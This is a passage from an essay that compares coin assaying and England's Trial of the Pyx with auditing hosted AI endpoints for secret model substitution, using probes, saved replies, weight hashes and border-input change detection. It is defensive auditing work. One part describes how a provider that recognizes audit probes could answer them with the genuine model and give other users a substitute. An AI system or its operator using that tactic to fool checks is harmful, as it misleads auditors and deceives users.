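Later contracts went much further, and by 1551 the coins were only 25 percent silver. The mint gained from this, as its charges rose from 2.22 percent of the silver under the previous contract to 16.67 percent in 1542 and 61.11 percent by April 1545.

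The Crown changed the trial plate as well. The Royal Mint Museum's *Henry VIII silver trial plate* gives the fineness of a surviving plate from 1542 as less than 0.800. The plate was made to the lowered standard, and the museum sees this as showing how far the debasement was "formalised". A coin passes if its metal is at least as good as the plate's, within the remedy. A trial against this plate could therefore show whether the mint's officers had put in as much silver as the king ordered, but not that he had ordered less. A coin that was 77.1 percent silver would have matched the new contract but fallen more than 15 percentage points short of an old sterling plate.

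The change also disrupted laws that used the coin as a measure. Robert Recorde, a mathematician and mint official, wrote in 1552 that people doubted whether they could still apply the old statutes on food and drink, because these depended on a standard of coin that had since changed. *Currency, conversation, and control* quotes the passage. The wording of the statutes was the same, but by Munro's figures, the silver in a penny had fallen from 0.639 grams in early 1542 to 0.108 grams in April 1551.

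A model's developer is in the king's position because it decides what the model's name refers to. When DeepSeek started serving V4.1 Flash under the name deepseek-v4-flash, an auditor using DeepSeek's current model as the reference would have found a perfect match. The auditor would have needed a reference from before the change to detect the replacement.

### Open weights and hashes

Anyone can keep such a reference for an open-weight model by downloading the weights, and can check the copy with a hash, a short string calculated from all the bits in a file. The widely used method SHA-256 gives a 64-character string for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives an entirely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If a developer publishes the hashes of its weights, anyone who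 downloads the files can confirm that their copies are exact.

A hash leaves no room for dispute over a quarter of a grain, because two files either match or they don't. But it doesn't show how much two files differ, so a quantized copy that answers almost exactly like the original fails the check just as an unrelated model would.

An auditor cannot calculate the hash of weights on someone else's server, because the server returns only text. The hash establishes that the auditor's own copy is the published one. To check whether the endpoint runs the same weights, the auditor has to compare its replies with those of the reference copy.

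That comparison requires more than the right weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts system prompts (standing instructions that the provider adds), misuse filters, sampling settings, software and even hardware as part of a hosted system's configuration. If an auditor runs the correct weights with the wrong prompt format, the reference is faulty, as Newton believed the 1707 plate to be, and an honest provider will appear to deviate. A careful reference therefore records the settings as well as the hash.

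### What makes a reference stable

Ristea and Mavroudis take their idea of a good reference from ordinary software. In Git, which tracks versions of code, a "branch" is a name that moves to the newest version, while a "commit hash" always refers to the same content. A model name like deepseek-flash, which DeepSeek points to its latest model, works like a branch.

Their definition starts with a set I of identifiers, such as model names, and a set S of system configurations. A resolution is a mapping

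r : I → S ∪ {⊥}

which takes an identifier to the configuration it refers to, or to ⊥ if it refers to nothing. The context C is the range of circumstances in which people want to rely on the identifier, for example a period of time, a country or a group of users. A reference is stable if the identifier leads to the same configuration throughout that context. In symbols, stable(r, i, C) holds if there is a single s in S ∪ {⊥} such that

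r(i; c) = s for every observation c in C

A claim about the system named i is "bound" if stable(r, i, C) holds and r(i) ≠ ⊥. The second condition excludes names that the provider has retired, which are stable but refer to no system. An unbound claim may well be true of the system someone once tested, but nobody can use the name to find out which system that was.

Stability depends on the context as well as the name. deepseek-v4-flash is not stable over any period that includes 10 September 2026, although it may have been stable for months before. Ristea and Mavroudis do not discuss coins, but their definition also fits the gold plates. The identifier is "standard gold", the context is the years 1660 to 1713, and the resolution is whichever plate the Treasury handed out. Newton measured three different alloys under that name, while the jury measured only one. Ristea and Mavroudis call a resolution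 unstable only when the configurations are "materially different", so people can agree on the definition and still disagree about how large a difference has to be to count.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Outsiders do not have a closed model's weights to hash, so they depend heavily on the provider's labels. Besides dated model names, OpenAI has offered a finer label, a field called system_fingerprint that one of its interfaces returns with each reply. OpenAI says the field identifies the configuration that served the request, and it advised developers to treat a change in the field as a sign that the system had changed.

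Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names, in batches of 100 identical requests. They kept the account, network address, prompt, random seed and other settings the same, with the temperature at zero, so that any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
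|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The chance that two randomly chosen replies have the same fingerprint is at most the share of replies with the most common one. Two random replies would therefore have different fingerprints at least 81 percent of the time for gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the steadiest of the six, and at least 92 percent of the time for gpt-4.1. An auditor who followed OpenAI's advice and treated every change as a warning would get warnings almost constantly.

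The fingerprint is a label for the whole serving configuration, so Ristea and Mavroudis's counts don't mean that OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4.1 hundreds of times in two months. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the fingerprint. A large service runs on many groups of machines, which may have different hardware or software versions. If each group has its own fingerprint, a customer whose requests go to different groups will see many fingerprints from identical weights. Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the replies, so their data don't show whether the model's behavior changed. The data do show that the fingerprint is not a stable reference, even for model names that include a date.

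The fingerprints may still have helped tell versions apart, as long as OpenAI filled in the field honestly. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o shared none with any other name in the study. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer interface does not return it.

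### Old replies as a reference

If the suspect is a reseller, the developer's own endpoint can serve as the reference for a closed model, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' audit. To check whether the developer has changed the model, outsiders instead need replies that somebody saved earlier.

Saved replies are a weaker reference than a working copy, partly because nobody can add to them. Suppose an evaluator sent a prompt m times last year and the model refused in a share p of cases. An auditor now sends the same prompt n times. If the model has not changed, the two shares will still differ by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of the difference) of

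√( p(1 − p) × (1/m + 1/n) )

With p = 0.5 and 100 replies on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two proportions is 7.1 percentage points. If the auditor pays for 10,000 new replies, it falls only to 5.0, because there are still only 100 old replies. With an open model, the auditor could generate as many reference replies as needed.

A record also covers only the questions somebody thought to ask. A researcher who had saved GPT-4o's answers to exam questions in early April 2025 could not have used them to measure the flattery that appeared later that month. And if the questions are public, a provider could tune a changed model to give the old answers. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some questions secret and replacing them over time. If the replies still match on the public questions but no longer on the secret ones, the provider has probably adapted to the test.

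### Which claims an outsider can test

| Claim about an endpoint | Open weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| "Same as the published weights" | Yes, by comparing replies with a copy whose hash matches | No, because there are no published weights |
| "Same as last month" | Yes, with a copy of last month's weights and a record of the settings | Only on prompts for which somebody saved replies last month |
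| "Same as the model that was evaluated" | Yes, if the evaluators recorded the hash and the settings | Only if the evaluators saved enough replies |

"Yes" here means a test can expose a large enough difference if the auditor asks the right questions. Matching replies make a substitution less likely but never rule it out.

The third claim matters most to regulators. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who examines a model before its release and later wants to know whether the public is getting the same one. Their other example is xAI's Grok. In late December 2025, reports emerged that it could generate sexualized images of minors, and the European Commission and a group of American state attorneys general took action. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

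Evaluators can easily make later checks possible by saving their prompts, the complete replies, the date and the settings. Stronger evidence of which closed model was tested requires the developer's cooperation, for instance through attestation, in which hardware signs a certificate of what is loaded.

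## Choosing the sample and how often to test

A reliable reference is useful only if the auditor compares the right replies with it. The Trial of the Pyx faces the same problem, because assayers can compare the trial plate only with the coins they receive. The law therefore regulates which coins go into the pyx, and how many.

### Coins straight from the Mint

Under *The Trial of the Pyx Order 1998*, the jury's sample comes from coins "ready for issue", meaning those that the Mint holds for circulation or has issued to banks for that purpose. Foremen at the Mint set the coins aside over the year, Grice writes, and the sample covers every batch of each denomination. The trial checks the Mint's production and not the money in circulation, so a forgery from a shop's till never reaches the jury.

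The share of coins that goes into the chest has varied widely. According to Encyclopedia of Money's *Trial of the Pyx (England)* (2015), a popular reference work, the sample in 1485 was ten shillings from every ten pounds of gold and two shillings from every hundred pounds of silver. If these were pounds of money, at 20 shillings to the pound, the chest received a twentieth of the gold coins and a thousandth of the silver.

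By 1866 the Mint sampled gold by the "journey", a batch weighing 15 troy pounds. Field describes how the deputy master took two coins from each journey. The Mint assayed one before releasing the batch and sealed the other for the public trial. A journey held about 701 sovereigns (gold pound coins), so each test received about one sovereign in 701.

The Mint now sets coins apart for trial at a rate that depends on the metal. Article 3 of the 1998 Order specified the rates, and *The Trial of the Pyx (Amendment) Order 2016* made most of the samples much smaller.

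| Metal | One coin in every ... (1998) | One coin in every ... (since December 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Silver, except Maundy coins | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Cupro-nickel | 5,000, or 20,000 for coins of up to ten pence | 20,000 |
| Nickel-brass | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Bimetallic | 5,000 | 10,000 |

These cuts probably explain why descriptions of the trial disagree about its size. The London Assay Office puts the sample at "normally more than 50,000" coins, while a Royal Mint press notice gives "normally no more than 50,000". Recent trials have been far smaller. The jury received 7,968 coins in 2022 (Canadian Coin News, *Largest coin in The Royal Mint's history passes Trial of the Pyx*), 6,432 in 2025 (Goldsmiths' Company, *Sixpences made from recycled silver pass the Trial of the Pyx*, 2025) and 7,838 in 2026 (Goldsmiths' Company, notice of the latest verdict). The Assay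 Office's page has photographs from 2015 and 2016, so its figure may well predate the cuts.

Only 2,700 of the coins in the 2022 trial were ordinary currency. Nearly all the rest were commemorative, presumably because the Mint must submit at least ten of each denomination no matter how few it makes.

Taking a coin from every batch ensures that the sample leaves no batch out, which a random draw from the whole year's coins would not. But one coin can only stand for 10,000 others if the batch is uniform. If a bad melt spoils a whole batch, the sampled coin is certain to be bad. If only 2 percent of the coins are bad, the sampled coin will be bad 2 percent of the time. Over 100 such batches, or a million gold coins, the chance of at least one bad coin in the sample is

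1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

Even then, the jury may not find it. Jurors assay about one coin in 50, or two of the hundred, and the chance that at least one of those two is bad is only about 4 percent. Scattered coins with the right weight but too little gold could easily escape the trial, so the Mint's own tests during production have to catch them.

The Mint itself draws the sample used to test its coins. In 1866 the sampled coins were kept in sealed packets in a chest with three locks, and the master, the deputy master and the Queen's Assay Master each held a key. This made it hard for any one officer to swap the coins, but all three worked at the Mint, and the locks did not ensure that the coins had been chosen at random.

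### Athens, where users chose the sample

Athens tested coins that were already in use. A law of 375/4 BC required a public tester to sit among the tables in the marketplace every day, except when he was needed in the Council chamber (Attic Inscriptions Online, *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*). Anyone with a doubtful coin could bring it to him. Sellers had to accept any coin he approved or lose the goods they had on sale that day.

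The tester also looked for plated coins, which have a thin layer of silver over cheap metal. If a coin had a bronze or lead core, or its silver was debased, he cut it through on the spot. The coin became the sacred property of the Mother of the Gods, and the Council took charge of it. A tester who failed to sit or did not test as the law required received fifty lashes. The law also provided for a second tester in the port of Piraeus, for shippers and merchants.

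According to Giovannini (1975), in *Athenian Currency in the Late Fifth and Early Fourth Century B.C.*, the Athenians passed this law when they no longer trusted their own coinage and sometimes refused to take it. A yearly trial of fresh coins would not have helped them much, because a buyer and a seller needed to know whether the coin being exchanged was good.

The Athenian system could catch bad coins from any source, including forgers outside the mint, but it could not measure how many bad coins there were. People mostly brought coins they doubted, so convincing forgeries stayed in circulation, and the share of bad coins at the tester's table was presumably much higher than in the city as a whole.

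Customers who complain about a strange answer from a hosted model select their evidence in much the same way. Their complaints help an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor cannot estimate the substitution rate ρ from them alone. The Athenian tester also had an advantage over the auditor, because he could cut a coin open and look at the core.

### Probes and saved replies

Probes are convenient because the auditor can choose questions on which two models are likely to differ, send them at any time and repeat them as often as needed. They contain no private customer information, and the auditor can publish the results. The audits of resellers and gateways in 2025 and 2026 all used probes.

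A probe's weakness is that it exists only for the test. If a mint struck a special coin for the inspector, testing it would show what the mint could do without establishing the quality of the coins it paid out. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that recognizes a probe can answer it with the genuine model and give everyone else the substitute. Passing the test is therefore good evidence about ordinary traffic only if the provider treats probes and ordinary requests alike.

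The Pyx avoids this problem by taking its sample from coins made for the public. The equivalent for a hosted model would be a sealed store of real replies. A customer's program would pick, say, one exchange in 1,000 at random and save the prompt, the reply, the model name, the settings and the time. It would encrypt the record and deposit a hash of it with a third party, so that any later change could be detected. At the end of the month, an auditor would open a random selection of records and compare the replies with the reference model's. This scheme and the costs below are inferences from the coin trial, and none of the audits described so far used the scheme.

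Its main advantage is that the provider has to answer before anyone knows which replies the auditor will test. It would also help after an incident like the one at Prime Intellect, where only customers who had saved their own outputs could check them.

Storing the sample would take little disk space. A company that sends a million requests a day and saves one in 1,000, at 10 kilobytes each, would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes a year. Privacy would be a much bigger problem. The prompts might contain medical histories, contracts or unpublished code, and the people who wrote them may never have agreed to let an auditor read them. To score a reply, the auditor may have to run the prompt again on the reference model. If the reference is the developer's own endpoint, the text goes to another company as well.

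Deleting names and other details before the audit would protect people, but it would also change the prompt, so the reference model would be answering a different question from the one the served model answered. Saving only harmless exchanges would avoid this, but the sample would no longer be random. An auditor can investigate last year's replies only if someone has kept them, while a hospital or law firm may want to delete them within days. Keeping replies longer also increases the amount of data a thief could take.

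Real replies may also contain less evidence than good probes do. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on ordinary text replies from nine commercial providers identified the provider about as often as guessing would. An auditor relying on saved replies would probably need many more of them, or a more sensitive statistical comparison.

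### How many requests an audit needs

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's system, IRIS, asks the endpoint for short random strings of digits or bits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ from model to model. At its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B began 41 percent of its "random" digit strings with 274. A truly random source would do so 0.1 percent of the time.

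IRIS counts a reply as a "tell" if it is sufficiently untypical of the reference model. Suppose that the provider sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute (the paper writes this share as ε), and that a reply from the substitute is a tell with probability q. Any one request then produces a tell from the substitute with probability ρq. If the requests are independent, the chance that m of them produce none is

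(1 − ρq)ᵐ ≈ exp(−ρqm)

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of a miss that the auditor is willing to take, gives

m = ln(1/δ) / (ρq)

Zhang, Zhang and Qin applied the formula to a subtle substitution. The reference was a 16-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the substitute was a 4-bit copy of the same model. When they asked for strings of 16 random bits, q was 0.42. With ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the number of requests is

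m = ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 2.996 / 0.042 ≈ 72

The measured value of q had a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.52, which puts m between 58 and 111.

The choice of probe matters a great deal. When the same two copies had to pick a number from a range of 100, q was only 0.06, hardly more than the rate of false tells. The size of the model mattered too. In a further test that ignored the length and format of the replies, q for the 16-bit strings rose from 0.35 with the 0.6-billion-weight model to 1.00 with a 4-billion-weight one. But even a perfect probe can't avoid the cost of a low substitution rate, because the auditor has to hit a substituted request before there is anything to detect. This table applies the formula with δ = 0.05:

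| Substitution rate ρ | Requests if q = 0.42 | Requests if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 72 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 714 | 300 |

Asking for longer strings does not reliably reduce the number of requests needed. In a test of telling three sizes of Qwen3 apart from a single reply, accuracy was 94 percent with 16 symbols and 89 percent with 256, and it fluctuated in between. Each symbol depends on the ones before it, so one long reply is not equivalent to many short ones.

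### Why false alarms raise the number

The figure of 72 comes from a rule that flags the provider after a single tell. That rule would be fine if the reference model never produced tells itself. In this experiment, however, the threshold allowed for tells in about 5 percent of honest replies. The chance that an honest provider gets through 72 requests without one is

0.95⁷² ≈ 2.5 percent

so the auditor would wrongly flag honest providers about 97 percent of the time.

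A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false tells. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole audit below 5 percent, the auditor needs a tell rate of at most 0.05/72 for honest replies, or about one in 1,440. Showing that the rate is this low takes many reference replies. By Zhang, Zhang and Qin's calculation, 1,000 reference replies without a single tell are enough for an audit of only 16 requests, and 3,000 are enough for 50. For 72 requests, the auditor would need about 4,300. A stricter threshold also misses more of the substitute's replies, which lowers q and raises m again.

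Alternatively, the auditor can keep the looser threshold and count the tells. With ρ = 0.1, the expected tell rate rises from 5 percent to

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 42 = 8.7 percent

In 72 replies this means about six tells instead of three or four, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 500 replies it means about 43 instead of 25, which is enough for a false-alarm rate of about 5 percent and a power of about 95 percent. Allowing for false tells therefore makes the audit about seven times as large. If the provider halves the substitution rate to 0.05, the number of replies needed rises to about 1,750, because in this kind of test m grows roughly with 1/ρ² instead of 1/ρ.

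IRIS's results with larger models are in line with this. Zhang, Zhang and Qin collected replies from 17 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and mixed the replies to imitate a cheating gateway. They used 80 requests per audit and compared the number of tells with the usual number for the reference.

| Substitution rate | Share of audits that detected it |
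|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

These averages cover only the 218 of the 272 model pairs that differed enough for the test to have a reasonable chance of working. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7 percent but varied widely between pairs, reaching 56 percent for one. The worst cases occurred where the sample of honest replies happened to contain no tells, so a few ordinary tells later looked suspicious. Before accusing a provider, an auditor should measure the false-alarm rate for the specific model involved.

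The formulas also assume that the provider decides separately for each request which model will answer. A gateway might instead send a whole session, or a busy hour's traffic, to the substitute. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated this for GPT-4o-mini with 30 percent of requests going to a small Llama model. With independent requests, 80 were enough to detect the substitution practically every time. When requests went to the same model in runs averaging 16, the detection rate fell to 77 percent. Eighty requests sent within a minute may all land in the same run, so it is better to spread them out.

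### When to test

Spreading the requests out also matters when a substitution is brief. The one at Prime Intellect lasted about 53 hours. If an auditor tests every T hours, and a substitution of that length is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, the chance that a test falls within it is 53/T, or 1 if T is 53 or less.

| Interval between tests | Hours | Chance that a test falls within the 53 hours |
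|---|---|---|
| One day | 24 | 100% |
| One week | 168 | 32% |
| One month | 720 | 7% |
| One year | 8,760 | 0.6% |

These chances are upper limits, because a test that runs during the substitution must also detect it. With a power of 85 percent, a weekly audit would have a 27 percent chance of detecting the substitute. People can also learn a regular schedule. Testing at random times, on average once a week, lowers the chance that a test falls within the 53 hours from 32 percent to 1 − exp(−53/168), or 27 percent, which seems a small reduction for being unpredictable.

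A yearly trial is enough for coins because the Mint samples them all year and only the judging is annual. If the Mint had struck bad coins for 53 hours in June, some of them would be in the chest the following February. But a probe sent in February samples only the model running then.

A sealed store of replies would preserve evidence in the same way. At 1,000 replies a day, it would hold about 2,200 from the 53 hours. The auditor would have to keep these apart from the rest, because they would make up only 0.6 percent of the year's 365,000 replies. The Mint has long sorted its samples by date. Encyclopedia of Money describes leather bags marked with the month of coinage, and in Field's time each packet carried a date. But an auditor who opens the store once a year can't warn anyone while a substitution is going on.

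More frequent tests produce more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent, an endpoint serving the advertised model would set off about one alarm a year if the auditor tested weekly and about 149 if hourly. Frequent testing therefore requires a test that is cheap and rarely wrong, or a second test to confirm each alarm.

### Hourly tests with border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a very cheap test called B3IT. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two highest-scoring first tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature close to zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, but with a border input the first token varies between the two.

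A tiny change in the weights can break such a tie. If two tokens have scores that differ by Δ, and no others come close, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

where T is now the temperature. Suppose that an update raises Δ from 0 to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, and an auditor would need a huge number of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50 to 99.995 percent. The second token practically disappears, and a handful of replies can reveal the change.

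Chauvin and colleagues suggest that exact ties, which should almost never happen in theory, are common in practice because computers round the scores and the same calculation can vary slightly between runs. To find border inputs, they send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that produce more than one first token. They then send each of these 50 times to record its normal mixture of first tokens. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each, for 15 requests in all, and measures how far the mixture has moved.

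Setting this up cost $0.0045 per endpoint. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, since each request needs only a few tokens. In laboratory tests on nine open models, which Chauvin and colleagues altered by various amounts, B3IT gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with this accuracy would cost $2.20 a year. The closest competing method that also used only text reached 88 percent and would cost $67 a year.

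Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. One of these is confirmed in the public change log of the provider Together AI, which on 29 January redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. Two changes in DeepSeek-V3 endpoints at other providers may reflect a similar replacement. It is unclear whether the other five were substitutions, routine updates or changes in the serving software.

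A change counted as lasting only if it followed at least four stable days and persisted for at least four more. This rule helps exclude random fluctuations, but it would also have excluded the 53-hour replacement at Prime Intellect. Hourly checks could have detected that replacement within a few hours if the auditor had been willing to act on much shorter disturbances and accept more false alarms.

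B3IT compares an endpoint only with its own past. If a reseller has served a substitute since the first day, the mixture never changes and the test detects no change. The test also does not work on every endpoint. In a separate survey of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 73 percent after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and for 78 percent after a longer search that included reasoning models.

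Low substitution rates are also a problem. If a provider sends 10 percent of requests to a substitute, the chance that a check of 15 requests misses it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21 percent. In most other checks, only one or two of the 15 replies would come from the substitute, too few to change the mix of replies much. B3IT is therefore better suited to detecting replacements that affect all or most requests. Some real faults affect fewer requests. Chauvin and colleagues mention infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

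An auditor could combine the two approaches by checking border inputs every hour and sending several hundred IRIS-style probes after an alarm. At the average prices Chauvin and colleagues paid, $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, 500 probes with 50 tokens in and 40 out would cost about three cents. The auditor would have to send them quickly, because new probes can't be used to identify the substitute once the original model is back. If daily checks at Prime Intellect had raised an alarm the first time they tested the substitute, the auditor would have had at least 29 hours left for the larger test.

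## Testing metal: touchstone, density and fire assay

A well-chosen sample is useful only if the tests can tell good metal from bad. The cheapest tests leave the coin intact, but they measure its weight, size or surface, which a forger can often match with very little precious metal. The most accurate tests measure the precious metal itself and destroy at least part of the coin.

### Weight and size

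Weighing a coin or measuring it with calipers does not damage it. The jury at the Pyx weighs selected coins and measures their diameters, according to the Royal Mint Museum.

Checks of weight and size work well against light metals, because a forger who uses one cannot get both right. CoinsWeekly's *How to Detect Counterfeits at All Times. Part 3* describes a fake sovereign with the correct diameter but a thickness of 1.56 millimeters instead of 1.36. Its density is 8.74 grams per cubic centimeter, about half that of 22-carat gold, so even with the extra thickness it should weigh only about 57 percent as much as a real sovereign. To match the weight, it would have to be about twice as thick as a real one.

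Checking a coin's weight and size does not reveal a fake whose metal has nearly the right density. It also does not reveal a small debasement, because making the coin very slightly thicker restores its weight.

### The touchstone

A touchstone is a fine-grained black stone, usually basalt. The tester rubs the coin on the stone to leave a streak, which removes only a smear of metal. Next to this streak, the tester makes others with "touch needles", strips of gold of known fineness, and then draws a line of acid across them all. The acid attacks copper, silver and zinc much faster than gold, so the streaks with less gold discolor more. The tester judges which needle's streak reacted most like the coin's.

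In *Methods for Determining Gold Content of Jewelry Metals* (1992), Mercer compared the touchstone test with three others on ten gold samples of known composition. She cites an accuracy of 10 to 20 parts per thousand for the touchstone, or 5 at best. But the result also depends on what the tester expects. Four experienced testers at Goldsmiths' Hall examined two samples of 10-carat gold and almost unanimously reported 9 carats, an error of about 42 parts per thousand. Jewelers in Britain rarely use 10-carat gold, while 9-carat gold is the most common kind. Mercer had much less experience but came closer to the correct value, probably because she knew too much about the samples.

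The streak comes from the coin's surface, so on a plated coin it may consist entirely of plating. Mercer writes that a skilled tester can sometimes notice plating because the streak reacts unevenly. Filing through the surface first is more reliable, but it damages the coin.

### Weighing in water

Weighing a coin in air and then in water gives its density without damaging it. In water, the coin seems lighter by the weight of the water it displaces. One cubic centimeter of water weighs about one gram, so the loss in grams gives the coin's volume in cubic centimeters. Dividing the weight in air by this loss gives the density.

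To predict the density of an alloy, add up the volumes of its parts. One gram of a silver-copper alloy with a silver share of w contains w grams of silver, which take up w/10.49 cubic centimeters, and 1 − w grams of copper, which take up (1 − w)/8.96. If the volumes do not change when the metals mix, the density is

ρ = 1 / (w/10.49 + (1 − w)/8.96)

where ρ stands for density, not for the substitution rate. For three coins of 10 grams each, this gives:

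| Coin | Silver share w | Density (g/cm³) | Loss in water (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling silver | 0.925 | 10.36 | 0.966 |
| Slightly debased | 0.900 | 10.31 | 0.970 |
| Silver-plated copper | 0.100 | 9.09 | 1.100 |

The plated coin loses 0.134 grams more than the sterling one, a 14 percent difference, which is enough for even a modest balance to detect. The debased coin loses only 0.004 grams more, or 0.4 percent. Kraut and Stern, in *The Density of Gold-Silver-Copper Alloys and its Calculation from the Chemical Composition*, put the error of such measurements at 0.5 to 1 percent or more, which is enough to hide the debasement. Real alloys do not follow the simple formula exactly, but a formula that Kraut and Stern fitted to measured densities also puts the two alloys 0.4 percent apart.

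A more precise balance reduces the error in measured density but does not eliminate it. Dong and Liu (2026), in *An Absolute Acoustic Readout of Plate Wave Speed for Bullion Authentication*, weighed small silver rounds (coin-like pieces of bullion). With a balance that read to 0.1 grams, their densities for fine silver ranged from 9.49 to 10.81, though no silver can be denser than about 10.49. With one that read to 0.1 milligrams, six rounds agreed to within 0.5 percent, but their average was 0.65 percent too high. They suspect a small error in the measured volumes, possibly from the thread that held each round in the water. Comparing each coin with a genuine one would cancel an error that affects both equally, but the remaining scatter is about as large as the effect of the debasement.

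The result also depends on the threshold. Dong and Liu accepted a piece as silver if it was not magnetic and had a density above 9.0. This rule correctly rejected their copper rounds, but it would accept the plated coin in the table, which has a density of 9.09. It also passed a tungsten disc with a density of 19.49, because it had no upper limit.

Density is a better guide to the fineness of gold than of silver, because gold is about twice as dense as the metals usually mixed with it. The LBMA, the trade association of the London bullion market, gives 19.32 for pure gold, 15.4 for an 18-carat alloy and about 11 for typical 9-carat gold. Replacing gold with copper in 25 parts per thousand of a 22-carat coin lowers its density by about 2.6 percent, six times the effect of the same debasement in sterling silver.

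Mercer nevertheless judged weighing in water unsuitable for gold. She had calculated the expected densities by averaging the metals' densities by weight, which gives figures that are too high. For one 14-carat sample she expected about 14.9 and measured 13.0. A calculation that adds the metals' volumes, and treats everything but the gold as copper, also gives 13.0, so the error was in her calculation, not the weighing.

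### Fire assay, step by step

A fire assay separates the gold from everything else and weighs it. It destroys the metal it uses, but it needs little: samples can be as small as 50 milligrams, according to Sheffield Assay Office's *From the Bible to State of the Art* (2019). Hinds, Sewell and Daoust, in *A Closer Look at Gold Bullion Fire Assay*, describe the process for a sample of 500 milligrams. If the sample is 22-carat gold, it should contain about 458 milligrams of gold, and the assay goes like this:

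1. **Adding silver.** The assayer weighs the sample and adds about 2.5 times as much silver as the gold expected, here some 1,150 milligrams. A little copper goes in as well, to keep the metal from cracking later. The assayer wraps everything in lead foil.
2. **Cupellation.** The packet goes into a cupel, a small porous cup made of bone ash or magnesite, in a furnace at 1,060 to 1,100°C. The metals melt. Over 20 minutes or so, the lead and other base metals turn into oxides, which soak into the cup. A bead of gold and silver remains.
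3. **Rolling.** The assayer flattens the bead to a strip about 0.25 millimeters thick, heats it to soften it, and curls it into a loose roll called a cornet.
4. **Parting.** Two baths of hot nitric acid of different strengths dissolve the silver. The gold keeps the shape of the cornet but is now full of tiny pores.
5. **Weighing.** The assayer heats the fragile cornet again to strengthen it, then weighs it. If it weighs 458.3 milligrams, the fineness is 458.3/500, or 0.917.

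Assayers add silver before using the acid because gold shields the silver inside an alloy that is mostly gold. Once gold makes up only about a quarter of the metal, the acid can reach and dissolve nearly all the silver, including what was added.

The Sheffield office puts the accuracy at about one part per thousand, or 0.5 milligrams for this sample, although its balances read to 0.001 milligrams. Most of the error therefore comes from the furnace and the acid. For example, the cupel's position in the furnace and the thickness of the strip can both affect the result. To check for such errors, the office processes at least two samples of 99.99 percent gold with every batch. In 1866, Field similarly put pieces of the trial plate through the furnace and the acid along with the metal from the coins.

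Hinds and colleagues write that nitric acid removes the base metals that survive cupellation but leaves platinum-group metals in the gold. Unless the assayer removes these separately, they are weighed with the gold and the assay overstates the gold content.

For silver, the assayer could stop after cupellation and weigh the bead, but cupellation loses some of the silver, on average 2 to 3 parts per thousand even with good work, according to 911Metallurgist's *Estimate Silver in Coinage*. The Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *The Hallmarking Process* describes titration instead. The assayer dissolves the sample in nitric acid and adds measured amounts of salt solution, which turns the silver into solid silver chloride. An electrode shows when no dissolved silver is left. Each gram of silver uses up about 0.54 grams of salt, so the assayer can calculate the amount of silver from the amount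 of salt, again to about one part per thousand. This is easily accurate enough to detect the debasement from 0.925 to 0.900 that weighing in water would miss.

### X-rays and the plated coin

The Goldsmiths' analysts also use X-ray fluorescence (XRF), according to Hughes in *Meet the guardians of gold*. The instrument fires X-rays at the metal, and each element gives off X-rays of characteristic energies. The office prefers this test for hallmarking finished jewelry because it leaves no mark. In Mercer's XRF tests, eight of the ten readings were within 3 parts per thousand of the known value. The largest error, 15 parts per thousand, was for an alloy for which she had no matching calibration standard.

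Those samples were alloys with the same composition throughout. An XRF reading of a plated coin can be precise yet give almost no information about the coin as a whole, because XRF measures only the outermost layer, which Dong and Liu put at tens of micrometers in a dense metal.

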